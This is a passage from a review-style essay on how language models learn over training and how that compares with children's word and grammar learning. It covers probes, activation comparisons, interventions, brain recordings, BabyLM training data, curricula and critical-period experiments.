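If children do learn words faster as they get older, it is probably not because the amount of speech they hear changes. In four sets of home recordings, adults said nearly the same number of words per hour as children got older. Frank adds that parents do not usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and that giving models simpler text first has not improved their learning.

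Maturation is one possible explanation. Over their first three years, children's memory improves and they recognize words faster, so they can take in more of each sentence. Nothing similar happens to a language model, whose size and design stay the same throughout training.

Children may also get better at learning words as they learn more language. If a cup and one other object are on the table, a child who knows "cup" and hears "pass me the whisk" can work out that the other object is the whisk. She can also use grammar to narrow down what a new verb means. A language model might benefit in the same way, since a sentence provides more information about an unfamiliar word when the rest of it is familiar. Any such benefit in Frank's models was too small to raise κ much above 1.

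In children, age and knowledge of the language normally increase together. Children adopted from abroad are an exception, because they may start learning English at three or four, with a more mature memory than an infant's but no English words. In *Disentangling the roles of age and knowledge in early language acquisition*, Coffey and Snedeker (2024) use such learners to study which words come first, and the same approach could be used to study how quickly words are learned. If maturation speeds up word learning, these children should need few exposures even for their first English words. If knowledge of the language speeds it up, they should start slowly, as infants do, and get faster as they learn more English.

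The corresponding experiment is easier with a language model. Researchers could take checkpoints from different points in training, give each the same few sentences containing an invented word, and measure how well it predicts that word in new sentences. Frank's experiments tracked words that appeared throughout the text, so they did not test this directly. If later checkpoints learned the invented word from fewer examples, the models would be learning to learn, even though their surprisal curves for ordinary words have a κ of about 1.

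## What changes inside the network

If a model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rises from 60% to 90%, it may have begun to track the subject, or it may only have learned more word pairs like "dogs bark". To find out which, researchers examine its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for each word. In a small GPT-2, every layer produces 768 of them per word. Researchers can run the same sentences through one checkpoint after another and study the activations in several ways:

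| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations for many words, each with a label such as "noun" | How accurately a small classifier predicts the labels |
| Activation comparison | Activations for the same words from two networks or checkpoints | A similarity score |
| Grammatical direction | Activations for pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences | How well one direction separates the two kinds |
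| Intervention | An activation that the researcher alters | The change in the model's predictions |

Only interventions directly test whether the model uses the information in its activations.

### What a probe can and cannot find

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) explains that a successful probe shows that a property correlates with the activations, but not that the model relies on it. For example, a model that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun would continue "the keys to the cabinet" with "is". A probe might still detect from the activations at "cabinet" that "keys" is plural, even though the model doesn't use that information to choose the verb.

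A probe can also learn the task itself. If every word has its own fixed list of random numbers, a classifier can learn that the list for "the" goes with "determiner" and the list for "dog" with "noun". Most words have one usual part of speech, so this classifier will score well without a language model.

The first study of how language models' representations develop was *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018). Saphra and Lopez trained an LSTM for 50 passes through 227 million tokens of Wikipedia. The accuracy of their probes hardly changed, although the model's predictions kept improving, so they concluded that probes are ineffective for studying how models learn.

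Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) had more success in *Probing Across Time*. They tested about 62 checkpoints of RoBERTa, a model that fills in hidden words, over a million training steps. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on random numbers of the kind just described. On properties like part of speech, the classifiers trained on RoBERTa's checkpoints made 97% of their improvement in the first fifth of training. On most tests of factual and commonsense knowledge, the model needed more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. Accuracy also rose early on many BLiMP contrasts, which are scored without a classifier, so the classifiers alone can't explain the early improvement.

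The two studies may disagree because they measured at different points in training. Saphra and Lopez tested their model only at the end of each pass through the training data, so it had trained on 227 million tokens before the first test. By then it may have learned most of what a part-of-speech probe can detect. Liu and colleagues saved checkpoints much more often at the start.

### Comparing activations

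Comparing two networks activation by activation is pointless, because the fifth activation in one has no particular connection to the fifth in the other. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced a measure that doesn't depend on such a match. Researchers run the same words through both networks and discard the directions in which the activations hardly vary. They then find a weighted sum of each network's activations such that the two sums correlate as highly as possible across the words. They repeat this for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and average the correlations. If one network's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, the score is 1.

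Saphra and Lopez compared their language model with small networks, each trained to predict only the next word's part of speech, its semantic category or the Wikipedia article it came from. If the language model learns to represent parts of speech, its activations should grow more like those of the part-of-speech network. The similarity score between two copies of the language model with different starting points never rose above about 0.64, which gives a rough upper limit. Networks trained on shuffled labels provided the lower limit.

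The language model's recurrent layers resembled the part-of-speech network most. Their resemblance to the article network started below the shuffled-label score and rose during training. Saphra and Lopez therefore concluded that the model learns parts of speech before topics. The rise is more informative than the gap between the two scores, because the article network was right only 36% of the time and may have represented topics poorly.

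In the first recurrent layer, the resemblance to all these networks fell and then rose. This U-shaped curve is unrelated to the loss of correct forms. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the networks all begin by learning the same simple properties of words and then specialize.

### Attention before grammar

An internal change sometimes coincides with a change in behaviour. Kendiukhov describes a study of 34 transformers in which every model with more than one layer developed induction heads after training on roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and attend to what came next. At the same point, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict what follows.

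*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), by Angelica Chen and colleagues, found a sequence of this kind for grammar. In models trained to fill in hidden words, some attention heads abruptly came to specialize in particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, during a steep drop in the loss. The models then abruptly improved at judging difficult grammatical contrasts. Both jumps also appeared on continuous measures, so a pass/fail cutoff did not cause them.

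Chen and colleagues suppressed the specialized attention during training to test whether it caused the improvement, since the timing alone doesn't show this. They found that the models needed it to develop their grammatical abilities. Suppressing it only briefly, however, produced a better final model, which suggests that it competes with other useful strategies.

### A direction for grammatical sentences

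Muckatira and colleagues' models reached 80% accuracy later on phrases absent from their training text than on phrases in it. For irregular participles, tested by whether a model prefers "The mushroom went bad" to "The mushroom gone bad", the delay was 500 to 600 steps, or about 50 to 60 million tokens, in all three runs of the model with 60 million weights. The researchers had a checkpoint every 100 steps, so they could look for internal changes during the delay.

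For each sentence pair whose phrases occurred in the text, the researchers took the final layer's activations at the last word and subtracted those for the ungrammatical sentence from those for the grammatical one. They averaged these differences to get a direction. To score a new sentence, they multiplied its activation by this direction, number by number, and added the results. With a direction of (2, 1), an activation of (3, 1) scores 7 and one of (1, 2) scores 4. They measured how well the direction worked by the probability that a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one, which is 50% if the direction is useless.

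The separation clearly improved during training for three of the five phenomena. Irregular participles were already well separated early, while accuracy on the absent phrases lagged behind. The models might have had the relevant knowledge before they used it, or the separation could reflect only a difference in word forms. The grammatical sentences in this set contain past forms like "went" and "broke", and the ungrammatical ones contain participles like "gone" and "broken", so a direction that distinguishes the two forms would separate the sentences even if the model had not learned where participles belong. Adding sentences that require a participle, such as "The mushroom has gone bad", would make the test more convincing.

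The opposite mismatch appeared in one kind of subject-verb agreement, where the sentence pairs differ in the noun, as in "The students perform" and "The student perform". In two of the three runs, the model passed 80% accuracy on the absent phrases, but the direction's separation stayed closer to chance. The model must have had the information in some form, so failing to find it along one direction, in one layer and at one word, doesn't show that the model lacks it.

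Muckatira and colleagues also calculated the effective rank of the differences, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. It was higher after the delay, and they conclude that the grammatical concept had spread over more directions. However, they first subtracted the average difference, which is the kind of direction they had used to separate the sentences. The remaining variation is in how the pairs differ from one another, and it could grow simply because the model represents individual words in more detail.

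Attention changed in only a few heads, where the word that differs between the two sentences came to attend more to the word it has to agree with. The increase was strongest in an early layer for determiner-noun agreement and in later layers for subject-verb agreement. This resembles the specialization that Chen and colleagues found, but Muckatira and colleagues did not suppress these heads to see whether accuracy would fall.

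### Altering an activation

In *Filling in the Mechanisms*, Desai and Nair (2026) used interventions to study sentences like "What did she see?" Linguists call "what" a filler. It comes first but is the object of "see", leaving a gap after the verb. Topic-first sentences like "The book, the author read" also have a filler and a gap, but children almost never hear them. Many linguists think both constructions depend on the same mechanism.

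The model was a small GPT-2 trained on the 100 million words of the BabyLM competition. Desai and Nair tested 19 checkpoints from the first pass through the text. After "Did the teacher like", the model should expect an object such as "him", but after "Who did the teacher like" it should expect a question mark. The researchers looked for a single direction that carries this difference. They took one activation from the base sentence, which has no filler, and one from the source sentence, which has one, and calculated

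new activation = base + a × (a · (source − base))

where a is the direction, scaled to length 1, and the dot means multiplying number by number and adding, as before. If the base is (1, 2), the source is (6, 2) and a is (0.6, 0.8), the difference is (5, 0) and its component along a is 3. The new activation is (2.8, 4.4). It matches the source sentence along a and is otherwise the same as the base. The rest of the network then continues from the altered activation. A training procedure adjusts a to make the model continue the base sentence as it would continue the source sentence.

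They measured the effect as the change in the log odds of the two continuations. For example, if the intervention changes the probability of "him" from 0.20 to 0.02 and that of the question mark from 0.01 to 0.30, the effect is ln(20) + ln(15) = 5.7.

The largest effect in any layer was about 0.8 after a million tokens and 3 after ten million, and it passed 8 after about 50 million. At 100 million tokens the results were as follows, taking the logarithms as natural:

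| Direction learned from | Tested on | Effect | Odds multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 10.56 | 39,000 |
| Topic-first sentences | Topic-first sentences | 9.79 | 18,000 |
| Topic-first sentences | Questions | 7.82 | 2,500 |
| Questions | Topic-first sentences | 6.21 | 500 |

A direction learned from one construction worked on the other, though less well, so the model represents the two partly in the same way. Transfer was stronger when the fillers in both constructions were people, or both were things. Directions transferred better from the rare construction to the common one, the opposite of what Desai and Nair had predicted, but this difference disappeared with further training.

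Desai and Nair conclude that the model needs far more language than children, who show some sensitivity to fillers and gaps at about 18 months. The effect of copying part of the network's state from the source sentence into the base sentence clearly grows during training, but its size depends on the model's confidence as well as on how it represents the filler. Copying the whole state would only make the model continue the base sentence as it continues the source. If an early checkpoint gives "him" and the question mark similar odds after both sentences, the effect has to be small. Dividing the effect by the difference in the model's odds after the two sentences when nothing is copied would correct for this.

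The comparison with children also depends on where moderate effects begin. Desai and Nair took their thresholds from tests of other models, where 3 to 6 counts as emerging to moderate, so the effect at ten million tokens is borderline rather than absent. They also acknowledge a problem with punctuation, since a direction that represents the end of a sentence could have the same effect as one that represents a gap.

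### Features that appear and disappear

Desai and Nair had to decide what to look for before they could find a direction for fillers. Sparse autoencoders let researchers search without choosing a target first. These small networks rewrite an activation as a combination of features from a long list, with only a few active for any word. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used a version called a crosscoder, which learns one list for several checkpoints at once, so researchers can follow the same feature through training. Their list had 16,384 features, learned from the middle layer of each checkpoint.

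They applied it to a Pythia model with a billion weights. The model's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% at 128 million tokens to over 90% at 4 billion, then stayed level. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the model's preference for the correct verb. The table shows how the total effect of some features was divided among three checkpoints.

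| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, like "scientists" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns made from verbs, like "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features for categories replaced features for particular pieces of words, and this continued long after accuracy had stopped rising. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features shared between languages, mainly English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, partly replaced features for a single language. This also continued after accuracy had stopped rising.

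This seems to be the reverse of what Jian and Manning found in GPT-2, which distinguished two classes of verbs before it distinguished verbs within a class. But they looked at the very beginning of training, and this Pythia model had already been trained on a billion tokens at the first checkpoint in the table. It could have made a few broad distinctions early and still relied on particular word pieces for agreement.

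Part of the shift towards categories could also come from how Bayazit and colleagues interpreted the features. They named each one by reading the passages that activated it most, and early features were often hard to name. The shares also don't distinguish helpful effects from harmful ones, so a feature that helps agreement at one checkpoint and harms it equally at another looks the same as one that helps at both.

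### Do embeddings settle after behaviour?

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that the models they studied settled on correct inflections before the models' word representations stopped changing. They tested the inflections with 32 short prompts, such as "I love" followed by "books." or "book." The full stop keeps the model from treating "book" as the start of a phrase like "book reviews". After the preferences levelled off, Pythia and OLMo 3 favoured the correct forms by a factor of about 30 to 35 overall. Every model still preferred "This book is my" to "This book is mine", probably because "is my" is so common.

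To track the representations, they calculated the cosine similarity between each word's embedding (the list of numbers that stands for the word) at each checkpoint and its embedding at the end of training. Cosine similarity is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. But all the embeddings could rotate together by 60 degrees late in training, with the later layers adjusting to match. Each word's similarity to its final embedding would then have been 0.5 before the rotation, even though the relations between words and the model's predictions never changed. SVCCA would give a score of 1 for the same embeddings.

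The results suggest that this is a problem. Pythia's embeddings levelled off after about 100 billion of its 300 billion training tokens, and OLMo 3's after about 2 trillion of 5.9 trillion, which in both cases is about a third of the way through training. If the measure showed how much text a model needs to learn what words mean, it would be strange for OLMo 3 to need 20 times as much as Pythia. OLMo 3's inflectional preferences also took about ten times as many tokens to level off, so some of the delay may come from how its developers trained it.

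A fair comparison with the order in which abilities appear in the model's behaviour would require testing the embeddings at each checkpoint, for example by checking whether "book" is already closer to "novel" than to "boot".

### Recordings from 46 people

Linnea Evanson and Jean-Rémi King, who had earlier compared GPT-2 with the Hebrew stages, also looked for a parallel in the brain. In *Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain*, Evanson, Bulteau and colleagues (2025) studied 46 French speakers aged 2 to 46 whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to evaluate severe epilepsy. They listened to an audiobook of *Le Petit Prince* for an average of 40 minutes while more than 7,400 electrodes recorded brain activity.

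The researchers first tried to predict this activity from the sounds and words in the book. In the superior temporal gyrus, a region important for hearing speech, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.053 at ages 2 to 5, 0.129 at ages 6 to 11 and 0.116 from age 12. They then predicted properties of the speech from the brain activity. This worked about equally well at all ages for speech sounds, but less well in the youngest group for properties of words, such as frequency and part of speech.

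They next replaced these properties with activations from Llama 3.1 as it processed the book's text. They used both the trained model and a version with random weights. The random version predicted some brain activity, but training improved the predictions, more so in the two older groups than in the youngest. Wav2vec 2.0, a model trained on recorded speech, gave less consistent differences between age groups.

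The researchers conclude that Llama learns representations "that can only be observed in the older groups" and that its training partly captures the brain's development. The first claim is too strong, because they also report that training improved the predictions within every age group. The second is based on only two versions of Llama, one untrained and one fully trained. Llama could have passed through states in between that resemble no child's brain.

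The age difference is uncertain, with one-sided *p*-values of 0.04 and 0.02 for the larger gains. Young children may also have followed the story less closely, which would weaken predictions from any good model of its words. The similar results for speech sounds are evidence against this, but with so few participants the study could easily have missed a real difference. Evanson and colleagues acknowledge that severe epilepsy may also affect how language develops in the brain.

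Repeating the analysis with checkpoints of a model like Pythia would be a better test. If models and brains develop in parallel, early checkpoints should predict the youngest children's brain activity relatively well, and later training should mainly improve predictions for older participants. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) connects brain predictions to a model's grammatical ability, but only in adults. It used brain scans of English, French and Chinese speakers listening to the same book. As the models gained formal linguistic competence (roughly, command of grammar), they began to predict activity better on one side of the brain than the other.

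### Asking a finished model to talk like a toddler

Asking a finished model to talk like a two-year-old does not show which errors it made earlier in training. The prompt changes the model's input but not its weights, and training has overwritten the weights from earlier checkpoints. The model's imitation of a toddler draws on its training text, which may include transcripts of children, parents' anecdotes and articles about why children say "goed". An adult actor playing a toddler uses similar knowledge, and the performance does not show when the actor learned to say "went".

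A model's real early stages look quite different from an imitation of a toddler. Chang and Bergen's models started with very frequent words like "the", which a good imitation would leave out, as in "want ball". A finished model can write "I goed" in a child's voice even if "goed" was never more probable than "went" at any of its checkpoints. Researchers could compare such imitations with CHILDES transcripts to find out what the model has learned about children's speech. To study the model's own development, they need its saved checkpoints or must train it again.

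## Whether child-like input and limits make models learn like children

Language models learn "the" long before "ball", while children say "ball" first. Networks may learn differently from children, but it may also matter that the models learned from encyclopedia articles, while children hear words in the presence of the objects they name. To separate these explanations, researchers train new models with one of the differences between a model's learning conditions and a child's reduced. They have changed the amount and kind of text, its order and the number of passes through it. They have also tried to imitate conversation and the way a child's brain matures.

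### What counts as child-sized

Much of this work comes from the BabyLM competition, which has run every year since 2023. The competition's central question is how a computational system can learn language from limited input, according to the call for its fourth edition, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). Most of the official tests examine finished models, but *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) describes one that tracks the surprisal of words across checkpoints and compares the curves with children's vocabulary data, as Chang and Bergen did.

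BabyLM's limits of 10 million and 100 million words do not restrict the kind of text a model is trained on. Bazin and colleagues compiled data on what made up the training text of winning BabyLM models and of models in several other studies. Both columns give shares of the whole text.

| Training text | Transcribed speech | Speech to children |
|---|---|---|
| First BabyLM, winner | 56% | 11% |
| Second BabyLM, winner | 19% | 10% |
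| Third BabyLM, winner with 10 million words | 58% | 0% |
| Third BabyLM, winner with 100 million words | 58% | 29% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | 75% | 18–40% |

A young child's input is all speech, some of it read aloud from books. But the Italian part of BabyBabelLM, a multilingual collection meant to be developmentally plausible, includes archives of final high school exams. Even CHILDES, the closest thing to a child's input, contains a good deal of the children's own speech.

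### More words

GPT-BERT, which won the second competition, scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after training on 100 million. An individual person scores roughly 90%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) includes a leaderboard snapshot from May 2026, in which the best entries to the fourth competition scored about 81% in English, 82% on a Dutch equivalent of BLiMP and 79% on a Chinese one.

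GPT-BERT therefore scored five points higher with 90 million more words. On some constructions, though, extra text does not help. Bazin and colleagues report that Yang's GPT-2 models were hardly better than chance at question formation after 10 million words, and failed in much the same way after 50 million. Several studies suggest that children process syntax much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. So a little more text would not be enough for these models to catch up with children.

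In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues looked at the other end of the range, using recordings from the homes of 20 English-speaking families. They trained separate models on each family's speech and on mixtures. The grammar test, Zorro, uses minimal pairs made from words that young children hear. The other test asks which of two everyday scenarios is plausible. These are the scores of the larger GPT-2, where guessing gives 50%:

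| Training text | Tokens | Grammar | Everyday knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, on average | 142,000 | 55% | 50% |
| Largest family | 726,000 | 58% | 50% |
| All 20 families | 2,842,000 | 67% | 50% |

The model begins to learn grammar before it has any measurable world knowledge, whereas a toddler who can't yet make a verb agree with its subject already knows that a dropped cup falls.

Models trained on similar amounts of speech from different families differed in score by several points. Feng and colleagues tested 175 properties of the speech as possible explanations and concluded that quality matters as well as quantity. The evidence for quality seems thin because there were only 25 training sets, and some of the best predictors, such as the number of words the child and the caregivers said, largely measure quantity. Combining speech from several families did not clearly improve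 scores. With the total held at about 730,000 tokens, mixtures of two to 20 families scored between 57% and 60%, and changing the random seed alone moved scores by two or three points.

### Speech to children

Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained models on five kinds of text, using about 24.5 million words of each. GPT-2 scored 78% on Zorro, a grammar test, whether it was trained on CHILDES transcripts of speech to children, Wikipedia or children's conversations invented by GPT-4. It scored 81% with film and television subtitles and 83% with the BabyLM mixture. Training on CHILDES gave the lowest score on a test of how well a model's judgments of similarity in word meaning match people's. The ranking changed with RoBERTa, which scored far higher on grammar when trained on the invented conversations than on the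 other texts. Judging by final scores, speech to children has no special value for these models.

The course of learning is more sensitive to the kind of text. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, the study in which verb meaning developed before syntax, trained each GPT-2 model on 10 million tokens of one kind of text: speech to children, adult conversation, mixed British writing or Wikipedia. The verb meaning test swaps one verb for another that is about as common, as in "You can sit out here by me" and "You can try out here by me". The syntax test covers subject-verb agreement. After one pass through speech to children, the models got almost 80% of the verb pairs right but fewer than 60% of the agreement pairs.

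This order looks child-like in one respect, since children use many verbs before they master the -s in "he sings". But the agreement test includes sentences like "The painter in front of the waiter enjoys", while utterances in the child-directed text average fewer than five words. A model can hardly learn agreement across phrases that its training text seldom contains. Models trained on adult conversation also had a large early lead in verb meaning, so the cause may be the short, repetitive sentences of speech in general.

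A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Shuffling the words within every training sentence lowered accuracy on verb meaning by 13 percentage points for models trained on speech to children and by about as much for those trained on adult conversation. The loss was slightly larger for both kinds of writing.

### Hearing everything once

A child hears each utterance once, but the first two BabyLM competitions let models train on their text any number of times, and the later ones allow ten passes. In the verb study, the models trained on written text closed most of the gap between verb meaning and agreement only after the third pass, so a single pass would not have shown this change.

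Repetition does not explain every difference between models and children. Frank's models showed no acceleration in word learning, whether they trained on the same text again or on more new text.

### Training in order of age

Parents say more complicated things to older children, so the order of the input might itself help learning. In *Order matters*, Huebner and Willits (2020) trained a simple recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, on five million words of speech to children. Presenting the speech in order of the children's ages improved how well the network grouped words by meaning, but not by grammatical category.

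The 2024 study by Feng and colleagues found no such benefit in GPT-2. They sorted the CHILDES conversations by the child's age, cut them into five sections and trained on each section ten times before moving on. Accuracy on Zorro was 75.6% in age order, 77.6% in reverse order and 76.9% in random order, with a spread of about one point between seeds. The loss on held-out text also followed much the same overall course in each order.

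This only partly tests the order in which a child hears language. About 90% of the CHILDES text comes from conversations with children aged two to five, so the sorted text contains little of the simplest speech. The training scheme may also hide a benefit of that order, because the model never returns to a section and can forget what it learned there.

BabyLM entrants have tried other ways of putting easy text first, ranking it by sentence length, variety of words or depth of grammatical structure. Bazin and colleagues report no consistent improvement from these rankings. Methods that use the model's own predictions to order the text have had substantial effects, but parents don't choose what to say to children this way.

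### Conversation, sight and sound

Feng and colleagues tested whether conversation matters by shuffling the utterances within each CHILDES conversation. Every sentence stayed intact, but answers no longer followed questions. GPT-2's accuracy on Zorro fell from 78.3% to 77.3%, and RoBERTa's from 58.4% to 56.0%. These losses are small, but any loss is a little surprising because Zorro tests single sentences. The effect on word meaning was larger. Shuffling the invented conversations made almost no difference, perhaps because their utterances average 13 words, while CHILDES utterances average about four, and a short reply like "on the table" means little without the question.

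This experiment changes only the order of the words in the text, whereas a child can also ask again, point, or refuse to answer. BabyLM has included a track in which a small model learns by interacting with a larger one, and another for models that receive images. If children learn concrete words early because they see the things named, adding pictures should make a model learn "ball" earlier and leave "if" roughly where it was in the learning order, a change that an improvement in the final score would not show.

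*Cross-Linguistic Effects in Bilingual Phoneme BabyLMs* (2026) moves closer to spoken input by training models on phonemes, the distinct speech sounds of a language, instead of spelling. A phoneme transcript shows when two words rhyme, but it leaves out the speaker's melody and pauses. It also presents speech already sorted into phonemes, which infants have to learn to do themselves.

### Starting small

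Children's memory improves while they learn to speak. In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) argued that starting with limited memory might help them learn. Elman trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in artificial-language sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when it received the full language from the start. It sometimes made the main verb agree with a distant subject but got an easier verb inside the relative clause wrong.

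Elman then trained the network in five phases, and it learned the language. The first phase had 10,000 simple sentences, and each later phase replaced another quarter of them with complex ones. But children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so in another simulation Elman kept the full language and limited the network's memory. In the first phase, the program erased the network's record of earlier words after every third or fourth word. Later phases lengthened this window by one word at a time, and the last removed the limit. The first phase took 12 passes through the sentences, and each later phase took five. The short memory had in effect hidden the long sentences early in training, and the network ended up performing as well as it had with the staged sentences.

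Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not replicate the benefit of training on simple sentences first. They trained similar networks 240 times on six versions of such a language, starting with simple sentences in half of the runs. Starting simple never improved the results and often made them worse, especially in the version most like Elman's, which had agreement rules but no restrictions based on meaning.

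*On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023) recounts Rohde and Plaut's later explanation that earlier studies may have stopped training the networks on complex sentences too soon. This is plausible because Elman's starting weights lay within 0.001 of zero, while Rohde and Plaut's ranged up to 1. In Saxe's deep linear networks, tiny starting weights lengthen the initial period of slow learning, and Elman may have stopped training during that period.

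Rohde and Plaut also argue that recurrent networks learn simple regularities before complex ones on their own. If so, a curriculum mostly repeats what gradient descent does anyway, which would explain why so many BabyLM curricula made little difference. One exception, described in the 2023 paper, is a language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues trained first on text containing only the 5,000 most frequent words, then the 10,000 most frequent, and so on. It performed worse than an ordinary model at first but better after enough training.

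Memory limits may deserve more attention than simplified text. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports both effects in transformers, so a limit that helps a model learn language can also make it worse at predicting people's reading times.

### Grammar that arrives in stages

Maturation could also give children access to grammatical categories one after another. Marcheva-Nash and colleagues simulated this with a program that estimates how often each grammatical rule applies. At each stage, the program received more rules but the same text, and it used the probabilities it had already learned as starting assumptions.

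The program improved at every stage when rules were introduced from the bottom of the syntax tree upwards. When conversational material came first, some stages made the program worse, and it made most of its progress in the last stage, which introduced the delayed rules for verb phrases. Across 72 matched settings, the bottom-up order usually did better on all three of the study's measures.

The evidence that the bottom-up order beats having every rule from the start is much weaker. The bottom-up order analyzed sentences slightly more accurately, but in its ten most accurate settings it did worse on the other two measures, with rule probabilities further from those of the reference grammar (a divergence of about 0.26, against 0.19) and slightly lower probabilities for children's own sentences. The simulation therefore supports one maturational order over another, but does not show that maturation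 helps.

### A critical period for a second language

People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early. Older learners also tend to keep their first language if they stop hearing it, whereas young children can lose theirs. Korean-born adoptees in France did not recognize Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. Researchers disagree about whether the brain becomes less adaptable because it matures or because of what it has already learned.

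Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether learning alone is enough to produce critical period effects. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa on English and either German or Finnish, with 600 million tokens per language and six passes through each. Some models learned both languages from the start, and others began English after finishing the first language.

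The late starters learned English as well as the simultaneous learners, or slightly better. They also improved sooner once English began, while the simultaneous learners improved more gradually. In a further experiment with English as the first language, models forgot almost all of it soon after the text switched to German or Finnish. Both results are the opposite of what happens in people. Extending the training to 48 passes per language did not help the models retain their first language.

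The two results are connected, which complicates the comparison with people. A model that starts English late and has forgotten German can use its whole network for English, but a person who learns English at 30 still speaks German. Models that kept training on their first language alongside English did not forget it. With this continued training, GPT-2 learned English less well than when first-language training stopped, but RoBERTa learned it better.

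Constantinescu and colleagues next made the networks less adaptable after the first language. They used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = loss on the second language + λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of first-language training, and Fᵢ estimates how much the first language depends on it. With λ at 20, changing a weight by 0.2 adds a penalty of 0.4 if its Fᵢ is 0.5, but only 0.008 if its Fᵢ is 0.01. With this penalty, the models kept much of their first language but learned the second less well. Their English levelled off early, and longer training improved it only a little.

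The penalty produced both human effects together, but the researchers chose when it began and how strong it was. Like the jump from 10 verbs to 420 in the 1986 past-tense network, it shows that a cause could produce a human effect, but not that it does so in children. Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge this.

Zeng, Feng and Frank (2026), in *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM*, also found no strong differences between ways of scheduling training in two languages. Their bilingual models did about as well in the first language as monolingual models, and performed strongly in the second. In Constantinescu's experiments, by contrast, models trained only on English did better than those that learned two languages simultaneously.

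Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, examined the weights and activations of a tiny GPT-2 that learned English and then German or Finnish. A penalty meant to protect the model's English reduced the movement of important weights by only about 6% and hardly changed the activations. But the model had little English to protect, because it had learned the language from 2,490 sentences in 70 training steps. The study also had only one run per condition.

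### What a model can establish about children

Children's input is compatible with many grammars, yet children in a community mostly settle on similar ones. Noam Chomsky and others infer that children are born with constraints on which grammars they consider. This is the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, and some researchers believe language models have refuted it.

They reason that if even one network without an innate constraint learns a pattern from a child's input, the constraint is not necessary for learning it. The network must lack the constraint, have no more evidence than a child has, and learn the pattern itself rather than a shortcut, but it need not resemble a child in any other way. Transformers probably meet the first condition, since they also learn to classify images and predict how proteins fold. The second is doubtful for a model trained on school exams or on ten passes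 through 100 million words. A model does not meet the third if it passes a test by using word frequencies or the nearest noun.

Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has not refuted the argument, because models with child-sized input still do badly on the constructions that the argument is about, such as questions. They add that these failures do not prove that the constraints exist, because a different network might succeed.

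The opposing view is that we can learn little about children from language models, because their input, objective and errors differ from children's. This objection holds if the models are used to support a claim about how children learn, and if these differences affect the result in question. Bazin and colleagues offer evidence that the differences do affect results. They found that changing the share of child-directed speech in the input had no consistent effect on models' test scores, whereas a model that learned as children do should respond to more child-like input.

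That inference holds only if speech directed at children affects how they learn syntax, which is uncertain. Tsimane children in Bolivia, for example, hear very little such speech. Bazin and colleagues reply that the share of speech of any kind should still matter. But they compare final scores, and the verb study found that speech and writing lead to different trajectories.

A model that is very unlike a child can still refute a claim about all learners. Constantinescu's models, for example, are a counterexample to the claim that any successful statistical learner will develop a critical period. They do not refute the narrower claim that learners with limited capacity develop one. Much smaller networks in earlier studies did become resistant to new learning, and Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that their own models had enough spare capacity to avoid this. Repeating the experiment with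 networks of several sizes would test that explanation.
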